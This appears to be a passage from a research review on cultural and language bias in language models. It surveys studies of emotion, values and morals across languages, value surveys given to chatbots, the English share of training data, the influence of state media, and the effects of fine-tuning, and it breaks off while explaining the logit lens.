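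The researchers tested the same contrast on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text-generation model. They gave it six situations in English and Japanese, such as winning an award in front of coworkers, and recorded the probability it assigned to "I feel proud", "happy", "ashamed" and "embarrassed" as the next sentence. The scores are sums of log probabilities, so a score closer to zero means a more probable sentence. After the award, "proud" scored −17.8 in English and −14.2 in Japanese, while "embarrassed" scored −23.9 in English and −27.8 in Japanese. Pride was therefore more probable in Japanese and embarrassment more probable in English, the opposite of what psychological research predicts. The pattern varied across the other situations, and the researchers found no consistent sign that GPT-3 had learned the cultural norm.

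Comparing such sums across languages is risky, because the same sentence splits into a different number of tokens in each language and every extra token lowers the total. Comparing two words within one language is somewhat safer. In the published figures, "proud" scored higher than "embarrassed" by a wider margin in Japanese than in English in all six situations. This result shows no sign of Japanese modesty, though the length of the Japanese word for "embarrassed" may account for some of the difference.

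### GPT-4 in Japanese, and GPT-4 told about Japan

The last test used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Havaldar and colleagues wrote 19 questions about situations in which emotional reactions differ between cultures, such as guests keeping their shoes on in one's home or parents moving in right after one's wedding. They indicated the culture either by naming a country in an English prompt, such as "You live in Japan", or by translating the question, for example into Japanese, without mentioning the country. Eight volunteers, two fluent in each of the four languages, rated every answer from 1 to 7 on how closely it matched what they would expect a native speaker to say.

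For Chinese and Japanese, both models did worse when asked in that language than when asked in English with the label. English answers got the highest ratings, and the method made no difference to them. In one example, GPT-4 was asked how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When asked in English with the label, it said it would be nervous and anxious but determined to resolve the problem. When asked in Japanese, it said it looked forward to "a fun and exciting experience" that would deepen the friendship.

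The researchers describe GPT-4 in Japanese as responding like an American who speaks the language but doesn't know the culture. But GPT-4 may simply have taken the question to be about a game. The Japanese verb in the question, *taiketsu suru*, can also mean to face off in a contest, which would explain the cheerful answer. American culture explains it less well, since few Americans would look forward to confronting a friend at home either.

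The ratings can't separate language from culture, because volunteers gave a single score for both. An answer in stiff Japanese would lose points even if its sentiment fit Japanese culture, while the English answer about life in Japan would not have this problem. The two raters in each pair agreed fairly well, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90, but two people are a very small sample of Japanese opinion. The study does show that in 2023 users could not rely on GPT-4 to infer the right cultural norms from the language of a question.

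### Survey questions with a blank

Values are harder to read from a model that only fills gaps, but Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, found a way. They turned questions from the Hofstede questionnaire and the World Values Survey into statements with a missing word. The question about having enough time for one's personal life became "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and the model had to choose between "important" and "unimportant". The score is

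log *P*(important) − log *P*(unimportant)

If a model gives the first word a probability of 0.08 and the second 0.02, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The team machine-translated the statements into 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country, including Greek, Urdu, Korean and German. They tested mBERT, XLM-R and an intermediate model, XLM, on the translations.

XLM-R's answers to the World Values Survey statements differed significantly between languages for 33 of the 78 pairs of countries, and mBERT's differed for 40. But none of the three models' scores matched the real surveys to a statistically significant degree on any Hofstede dimension or any of the 11 survey topics. The models didn't reliably match one another either. On individualism, the scores from mBERT and XLM had a slight negative correlation, although both models were trained on Wikipedia.

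With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate match. The scoring method may also have produced some of the differences. If a language's word for "unimportant" is rare, a model will tend to rate everything as important in that language, whatever its speakers value. Because English was not among the 13 languages, the study can't show whether the answers leaned towards English.

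### A moral scale, and what poison did to it

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, studied English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. They used an existing method that puts verbs such as "smile" or "kill" into questions like "Should I ...?" and finds the direction in which the resulting embeddings vary most. For well-chosen verbs, this direction runs roughly from bad to good, so any new phrase can be scored from about −1 to 1. They checked the scores against people's moral ratings from an earlier survey.

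The method mostly failed with raw embeddings. XLM-R's scores correlated with people's at −0.30 in English and 0.10 in Chinese. The correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 only after the researchers trained every model further on a task about the meaning of sentences. The emotion study's version of XLM-R had no such extra training, so some of the low similarities between that study's single-language models may reflect poor sentence embeddings rather than different emotional cultures.

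After the extra training, Hämmerl and colleagues could compare moral scores between languages in three kinds of model.

| Languages compared | Separate single-language models | One multilingual model, no paired translations | One multilingual model trained on paired translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| English and Chinese | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| English and Arabic | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
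| English and Czech | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Arabic and Czech | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Sharing a model brought German and Chinese a little closer to English, but not Arabic or Czech. Training on paired translations, the method of Reimers and Gurevych, made all five languages almost identical. The resulting correlations between languages are higher than those between any model and the people surveyed, and Hämmerl and colleagues think this similarity is artificial. This is good evidence for the emotion study's claim that training a model to treat translations alike removes differences between languages. It gives much less support to the claim that every multilingual model makes its other languages more like English. The high figures for separate models also call for some caution, because the extra training used translations of the same English examples.

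When the team ran film subtitles through the models, the largest disagreements between languages were usually mistakes. XLM-R scored the German "Pures Gift", meaning "pure poison", at 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word for a present. The German-only model gave it −0.61. XLM-R also gave a strongly approving score of 0.90 to "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!"), and a mildly approving one to the Czech for "You're a murderer!", possibly because the Czech word resembles the Russian for "doctor". Anyone who saw only the scores might mistake the model's poor grasp of a language for a different moral attitude. These errors occurred even in languages with plenty of training text.

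Finally, Hämmerl and colleagues gave the models a standard questionnaire on moral principles such as fairness, loyalty and purity. No model's pattern of answers matched the average human pattern in any of the countries they checked. The questionnaire includes a statement to catch inattentive respondents, "It is better to do good than to do bad". The models' scores for it ranged from slightly positive to −0.55, and a person who answered that way would probably be excluded from the survey.

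Later work on morals has partly answered their question about English. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that multilingual models did not apply English moral norms to every language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 openly downloadable models in six languages and found that their moral judgements differed substantially by language. The reasoning behind those judgements was more alike and only partly matched local norms. Differences between languages and a poor fit with local beliefs therefore persisted in models that came after the gap-filling ones.

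### Has anyone repeated the emotion study?

Researchers don't appear to have repeated the comparison of 271 words on newer models, though they have retested how models behave. The closest behavioural test is CEDAR, a benchmark of situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning in East Asia and perhaps a party elsewhere. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which has 10,962 items in seven languages, compared with 2,400 items in the earlier *CULEMO* (2025). At least five native speakers labelled each item with one of 14 emotions, and the majority's choice counts as the right answer for that language.

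The 17 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, performed poorly on this task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average on the text-only items, at 47.3%, scoring 57.5% in English and 36.3% in Japanese. Japanese speakers chose embarrassment for 326 of the 1,166 text situations, about twice as many as English speakers did. On the Japanese items, the models predicted unpleasant, subdued emotions (embarrassment and sadness) too rarely, a mistake that recalls the test of pride and shame. The shortfall was roughly 20% of all items.

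Dai and colleagues also varied the prompt language for two models. On Japanese items with pictures, Google's Gemma 3 got 30.5% right with Japanese prompts, 44.1% with English ones and 39.3% with Arabic ones. This agrees with the eight volunteers' findings for GPT-4, but Dai's team used many more questions and scored the answers against native speakers' labels. The researchers suspect that the models work through English internally, but they didn't test that, and it would not explain why Arabic prompts did better than Japanese ones. GPT-4.5 translated the items from English, and the items are unusually difficult by design. They were selected partly because three models predicted different emotions for them in different languages. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how models handle ordinary requests, and the test measured how well models predict feelings, not how well they respond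 to them.

The later work closest to the embedding studies uses other methods. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 for 26 emotions in English and Chinese. In both languages, pleasantness and intensity organised the emotion words, much as they do in human ratings, and the models' internal features predicted how people rated individual words. Some of those features were common to both languages and some were specific to one. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also reports that Llama 3.1 represents emotions in similar ways across languages. These similarities do not show a pull towards English, because people's emotions may be largely alike across languages.

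*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, and its results complicate the idea that models simply have Western emotions. The European American participants expressed emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger, more strongly than ones that bind people together, such as friendliness and guilt. All six models showed the reverse pattern when told to answer as European Americans, although one would expect English text to represent that group best. For Latin Americans, switching the prompts from Spanish to English improved every model's overall match with the human findings by between one and four points on a scale from −9 to 9.

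## Value surveys given to chatbots, 2023 to 2024

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made it much easier to question a model about values. Arora and colleagues had needed to rewrite survey questions as sentences with a missing word, but a chatbot can answer the original multiple-choice questions. Over the next two years, the usual way to study cultural bias became to give a chatbot a questionnaire that people in many countries had already answered, then look for the country whose answers were most like the chatbot's.

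### Finding the nearest country

In an invented example, a survey asks whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. In country A, 30% of people agree and 70% disagree, while in country B, 80% agree and 20% disagree. A researcher puts the question to a chatbot many times, or reads off the probability it assigns to each option, and gets 10% for "agree" and 90% for "disagree". The chatbot's answers are closer to country A's, but a researcher comparing answers to thousands of questions needs a score that can be averaged.

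Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, use a score that compares each set of percentages with the halfway point between them:

similarity = 1 − √(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*))

Here *p* is the model's share for an option, *q* is the country's share, and *m* is the average of the two. For country A, *m* is 20% for agreeing and 80% for disagreeing. The first sum is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8), or about 0.053, and the second is about 0.041. The average of the two sums is 0.047, and its square root is 0.22. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.37 for country B. Scores range from 0, when the percentages have no overlap, to 1, when they are identical. The researcher averages the scores over all the questions and ranks the countries.

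A model's answers can differ widely even from those of the country they match most closely. Durmus and colleagues tested a model on a survey question that asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. The United States was the closest of the three but still about 40 points away, because the model put almost all its probability on one answer and Americans were divided.

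In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked an early Google model questions from the World Values Survey. Its answers about having homosexuals as neighbours were most similar to those of Russia and Vietnam and least similar to those of the Netherlands.

### Where the models landed

Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions, with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and 353 from the World Values Survey. They put the questions in English to one of Anthropic's chat models, without mentioning a country. The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The main conclusions stayed much the same when the team shuffled the order of the answer options.

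In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT. They sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question in the World Values Survey, roughly as many as the survey collects in one country, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations on the 262 variables left after data cleaning. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

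For each nation, they also measured how similar GPT's answers were to the average human answers across all the variables. An existing measure of cultural distance from the United States was available for 49 nations. The correlation between similarity and distance was −0.70, so GPT's answers tended to be less like those of people in nations culturally further from the United States.

Atari and colleagues describe this as a bias towards WEIRD societies, an acronym from psychology for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Wealth may matter as much as being Western. GPT's resemblance to a nation correlated even more strongly with the nation's income per person and its score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, at 0.85 for each. Spanish-speaking Uruguay was one of the two countries GPT most resembled. GPT might therefore resemble prosperous societies rather than English-speaking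 ones, though people in prosperous societies also write a disproportionate share of the internet.

The resemblance extended beyond opinions to how GPT grouped words. In one psychological test, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that belong together. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, which are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. However, when the researchers reduced the survey answers to their main patterns of variation, GPT was an outlier from every human population, including Western ones, on the third and fourth patterns.

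### Ten questions and a map

A widely cited version of this finding uses the Inglehart-Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values on the right, which include tolerance and trust. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular ones at the top.

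Ten survey items determine a country's position. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), five of them belong to the horizontal axis: happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether security should take priority over self-expression. The other five cover the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and an index of whether children should learn independence or obedience.

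Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) explain how the answers become a point in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They first put all the questions on a common scale by subtracting each question's average answer and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers about homosexuality average 4 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, an answer of 10 becomes +2.

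A technique called principal component analysis then finds weights for the ten answers. It chooses them so that the weighted total varies as much as possible from person to person, then finds a second set of weights that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A further adjustment, called a rotation, makes each total depend mainly on a few of the questions. Every respondent now has two totals, *PC*₁ and *PC*₂, which two formulas convert into map coordinates:

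*x* = 1.81 *PC*₁ + 0.38

*y* = 1.61 *PC*₂ − 0.01

A country's point is the average of its respondents' points. A chatbot's answers go through the same steps with the same weights. For example, a model with totals of 1.5 and 0.3 would be at about (3.1, 0.5). A country at (0.1, −1.5) is three units to the left and two below, so the distance between them is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so points close together on the map can still represent different answers to many questions.

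Tao and colleagues built the map from the answers of 393,536 people and placed 107 countries and territories on it. They then asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), to answer the ten questions in English as "an average human being". They repeated this with nine other wordings, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. PNAS Nexus published the study in September 2024.

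All five models were on the self-expression side, near English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearest to Sweden, and GPT-4 was nearest to Australia. The models varied more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time. The paper names the three countries nearest to each model, and the United States is never among them, so describing the models' values as American is only roughly right.

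### Naming a country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues then asked each model to answer as an average human being born and living in a particular country, such as Thailand. They did this for all 107 countries and territories and measured how far each answer was from the real population's position.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries that came closer |
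|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The label reduced the average distance by about a third for the three newest models and by much less for the older two. Its effect also varied greatly between countries. For Jordan, it cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland, it increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. It had a similar effect for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra. GPT-4o's default answers already almost matched Finland's, so any change was likely to increase the distance, but an increase of more than two units is surprisingly large. An English-speaking Finn who mentioned her nationality might get answers less typical of Finland than if she hadn't mentioned it.

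Part of the reason may be that the model exaggerates differences between countries. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the figure rose to 73.9%, and its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Only about 31% of Russians actually chose "morally unacceptable", almost the same share as in the United States, and 42% of Russians called such sex acceptable.

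Across all questions, naming one of six countries generally made that country the closest match. Naming a country can therefore improve a model's average score while producing caricatured answers on particular subjects.

### Changing the language

Researchers also asked whether the language of the question would have the same effect as a label. In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT the 24 questions of the Hofstede questionnaire for each of five countries. They named the nationality every time, as in "For an average Chinese", and used two English wordings and the country's own language. They calculated ChatGPT's scores on the six Hofstede dimensions and, for each country, correlated the rank order of those scores with that of the published ones.

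| Country | First English wording | Second English wording | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 | 0.41 | – |
| China | −0.77 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Germany | −0.66 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spain | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was best aligned with American culture and that English prompts reduced the differences between cultures in its answers. In one example, ChatGPT said in English that an average Japanese person considers time for personal life "of utmost importance", but in Japanese it rated it two steps lower.

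The statistics are too weak to support much of this. Each of the 14 correlations is based on only six scores, and none is statistically significant. The researchers also set the questionnaire's unknown constants to zero, which can change the order of a country's six scores. Rewording the English prompt about China changed 10 of the 24 answers, while translating it into Chinese changed 5.

The published scores don't clearly show flattening either. Among the four countries other than the United States, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was the same in English as in the local languages on three dimensions. It was wider in the local languages on two and narrower on one.

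Durmus and colleagues used a much larger set of questions, GlobalOpinionQA, and had their model translate it into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Native speakers checked 100 of the translated questions and gave them average ratings between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. This time the questions did not name a country. Asking in a given language did not make the model's answers most similar to those of the people who speak it. When the questions were in Russian, the answers were still closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to opinion in Russia.

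Individual answers could still depend on whether a label or a language indicated the country. One question asked whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests. Asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model said that the government should be able to prevent such statements, as 57% of Turkish respondents did. Asked directly in Turkish, it defended free speech. This is not quite a fair test of language, because one prompt requested a prediction about Turks and the other requested an opinion. (Later studies changed only the language.)

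AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared Arabic with English more closely. They matched 303 people who had taken the World Values Survey in Egypt with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Four models then answered 30 questions in the role of each person, in both languages. The prompt also gave the person's region, such as Cairo, which indicated the country in either language.

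The models answered four paraphrases of each question five times, and the most frequent of the five answers counted. An answer that matched the real person's scored 1. On questions with ordered options, a near miss earned partial credit:

score = 1 − |model's option − person's option| / (number of options − 1)

If a person chose option 3 of 4 and the model chose option 2, the score was 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The team left out cases where the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, since those couldn't show which culture the model resembled. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

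| Model | Egyptians, English prompts | Egyptians, Arabic prompts | Americans, English prompts | Americans, Arabic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0 | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

GPT-3.5 and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, matched Egyptians better in Arabic and Americans better in English. Llama 2, which Meta trained mainly on English, matched Egyptians worse in Arabic than in English, which the researchers attribute to a lack of Arabic text in its training data. mT0, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, matched Americans better in Arabic than in English. That result is hard to explain if using a language brings out the culture associated with it.

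Switching languages changed the scores by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The gap between the two populations was much larger, with scores averaging 59.1 for Americans and 47.2 for Egyptians. The models also matched educated and upper-class people better than less educated and working-class people. Even an Egyptian who writes in Arabic may therefore get answers that better suit educated and upper-class Egyptians.

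### Is the training data the reason?

When asked survey questions in English with no country named, the models gave answers most like those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and a few others such as Uruguay. The evidence for this is good, since different teams using different sets of questions found it in models from two companies. However, later work has raised doubts about whether such answers measure a model's values at all.

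The cause of these results is much less certain. Cao and colleagues thought the abundance of English training text was the likely reason for ChatGPT's American lean, and Atari and colleagues thought training text from WEIRD populations was "most likely" the cause. Durmus and colleagues named English training text and English human feedback as likely causes. Tao and colleagues suggested more cautiously that the English prompts, the training text or the values of OpenAI's American developers might be responsible, and said they could only speculate about why the models differed on the vertical axis. None of the four teams trained two models that differed only in the language of their training text, which would have been a direct test.

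Durmus and colleagues checked whether the amount of fine-tuning on human feedback affected whose opinions their model resembled, and were surprised to find no strong effect. This makes human feedback a less likely cause of the resemblance, at least for that model, and slightly strengthens the case that the pretraining text is responsible.

AlKhamissi and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether training text affects whose answers a model gives. They compared Llama 2 with AceGPT, a version of it trained further on Arabic and English. AceGPT scored 4.8 points higher than Llama 2 on matching Egyptians when prompted in Arabic, and 9.4 points lower on matching Americans when prompted in English. Training text therefore probably does affect the answers, although the drop for Americans was larger than the gain for Egyptians and may partly reflect poorer performance in English. mT0 still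 matched Americans better than Egyptians, despite its more balanced mixture of languages.

Newer models lean much the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with 12 models, including several Chinese ones, and all ten that answered enough questions landed on the self-expression side. They also found that changing the tone of the prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 units. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave personal dilemmas to versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and found their advice more individualistic overall than survey data from ten countries would suggest, although for Japan it was less individualistic.

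*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were also closer to the United States than to China, and concludes that the bias does not depend only on where a company builds its model. The result is evidence against blaming American developers alone. It is weaker evidence about the role of training text, because a Chinese company can also train its models on large amounts of English.

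## English in the training data and inside the model

Researchers need to know what text each model learned from to tell whether English text makes models lean towards Western opinion, but they can seldom find out. The most familiar figures describe old models. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the English share of the training text at about 93% for GPT-3 and nearly 90% for Meta's Llama 2.

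### How much of the text is English

A tiny share of the training data can be a lot of text. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that 89.70% of them were English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. The Chinese share comes to 2.6 billion tokens, enough for the model to write some Chinese, but there were about 690 English tokens for every Chinese one.

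Comparable figures for the models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. AI companies do not provide access to their data sources, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* suggests that uneven amounts and kinds of text may explain why Claude expresses different values in different languages, but it gives no percentages and says the company does not yet know the cause. Companies that let anyone download a model may still keep its training text private, as Meta did with Llama 2 and the French company Mistral did with its first model (Ryan, Held and Yang, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, 2024).

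The nearest substitutes are open web collections, which anyone can inspect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the largest. FineWeb has over 15 trillion tokens of English, and FineWeb-2 has over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, English makes up nearly four fifths of their combined words. However, a company may oversample the smaller languages in training, as the developers of XLM-R did.

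Researchers have seldom directly tested the effect of the amount of training data in a given language. The comparison of Llama 2 with its Arabic-adapted version, AceGPT, suggests that the mix of languages matters, but in another study, an Arabic-trained model's answers were no closer to those of Arab survey respondents. Most of the other evidence is correlational.

### Who writes the text in each language

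The kind of text may matter as much as the amount. Web pages in a language are a poor sample of what its speakers think, especially where a government controls publishing. Li and colleagues measured one part of this problem by searching both FineWeb collections for the web addresses of state media, from public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets under government control.

State media made up between about 0.2% and 0.6% of English pages. In some smaller languages the share was far higher.

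| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

A model that learns Uyghur from the web learns much of it from text produced by governments. Web text in Nynorsk and Māori also comes heavily from state media, but those outlets are independent public broadcasters.

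The government-controlled share of English-language state media rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, while most controlled outlets did not. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, which exaggerates the change somewhat. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%. Russian outlets supplied 8.26 million of the English pages, more than British or Australian outlets, so English text does not always express the views of English-speaking countries.

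Counting state outlets misses the effect of censorship on everyone else. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open model, argues that Russia's 2023 expansion of its law on "LGBT propaganda" effectively made it a crime to disagree publicly with the state's position. Ordinary Russian pages on the subject would then also lean towards that position. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian text by topic, in addition to blocking known sources of disinformation. State outlets account for only 1.0% of the Russian pages in FineWeb-2, so if the argument is right, most of the skew is in text that blocking those outlets would not remove.

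### The state media experiment

None of these counts shows that such text changes a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested that directly in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026). They further pretrained a version of Llama 2 on Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripts or curates, then asked the original and retrained models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics.

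After retraining on only 6,400 documents, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons when the question was in Chinese, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had no effect. According to Princeton SPIA, state-scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, so the shift can't come just from extra training on Chinese text. The shift also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, which share some tokens with Chinese.

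This is the best causal evidence that text in one language can change the attitudes a model expresses in that language. It does not show how large the effect is in a commercial model. The 6,400 documents were concentrated at the end of training, whereas a commercial model's training data mixes such documents with billions of others, and the model is then fine-tuned.

The researchers therefore looked for signs that ordinary training has the same effect. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for five-word sequences that occur in state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which was 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 24% matched. Li and colleagues put state media at 0.2% of Chinese pages, but they counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. Much of the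 difference probably comes from newspapers, apps and ordinary websites that copy the official wording.

Commercial models have evidently learned from this material. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state-coordinated media, they supplied the second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for general web text. Nine annotators compared commercial models' Chinese and English answers about China, without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of pairs. When the team later repeated the comparison with newer models, every one also gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

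The last of the six studies extends the comparison to 37 countries, each with its own dominant language. In countries with less press freedom, models answered more favourably about the government in the country's language than in English. In countries with more press freedom, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and their citizens may praise the government online out of conviction or fear, independently of state media. The Chinese experiment makes the training text a plausible cause in other countries, but China is the only case in which anyone changed the text and measured the result.

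English dominance does not explain these differences between languages well. If English overrode the other languages, a model's answers would present much the same view of the Chinese government in Chinese as in English.

State media can also affect an answer without being in the training text, because many assistants search the web before they reply. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media and asked about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. Articles in English, which the outlets write for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

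### Translated text

Translation could bring one culture's norms into another culture's language. If a website translates American advice on marriage into Swahili, a model trained on it may learn to give American advice in good Swahili. Because Swahili has less original text than larger languages do, each translated page would also have more influence on what the model learns in Swahili.

The main evidence that this could happen comes from Hämmerl and colleagues, who found that training on paired translations made moral scores almost identical across languages. But that method is designed to make translations match, while a language model only learns to predict translated pages along with everything else, so it is still unknown how much those pages contribute.

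### What fine-tuning adds

Pretraining text comes from millions of people, but a small team chooses the examples and ratings for fine-tuning. OpenAI's early raters, for example, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Ryan, Held and Yang measured the effect of fine-tuning by testing the same models before and after it. They used nine models, all built on Llama 2 or Mistral's first model, and 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered.

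Every fine-tuning procedure moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but there was no clear change relative to Brazil, Germany and Australia. The measure is the gap between two similarity scores. For example, if a model's similarity to Americans rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and its similarity to Nigerians rises from 0.58 to 0.60, it has moved closer to both, but the gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.06.

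This seems to conflict with Durmus and colleagues' finding that the amount of human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. But Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of one kind of fine-tuning, while Ryan and colleagues started from models with none. A model fresh from pretraining is often bad at multiple-choice questions and may spread its probability almost evenly over the options, which would make its answers about equally unlike those of every country. Some of the gap may have appeared simply because the models learned to give definite answers.

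The study also can't show that raters passed on their national opinions, because only one of the four finished chat models learned from human ratings, and the other three learned from GPT-4's. One of those three, Starling, had a separate reward model, a program that scores answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. On a set of Reddit questions about countries, this program rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but the chat model trained on its scores did not seem to pick up the bias.

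Fine-tuning also widened a gap among English speakers. The researchers gave the models transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian players in a game where one player describes a secret word and another guesses it. Before fine-tuning, the models guessed badly for all three groups. The first stage of fine-tuning, which uses example answers, raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points on American transcripts, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Across the models, the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. The second stage, which uses ratings, made much less difference. If the same is true of opinions, critics who focus on the raters may be focusing on the less important stage.

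The results were more encouraging in other languages. Tülu's developers meant to fine-tune it on English, but 13.1% of its fine-tuning examples were in other languages, mostly because they included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Tülu got better at answering questions in most of the nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got worse in six of them. The two models started from different pretrained models, which may explain some of the difference, but the comparison suggests that a modest number of examples in a language can help a lot.

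### How to read out a middle layer

Wendler and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to test whether Llama 2 translates a Chinese question into English, works out the answer and translates it back, as many people assume.

The largest Llama 2 model represents each token of the prompt as a list of 8,192 numbers. The list passes through 80 layers, each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, the software compares the list for the final token with a stored list for each of the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products, which gives every token a score *z*. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

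*P*(token) = *e*^*z* / Σ *e*^*z*

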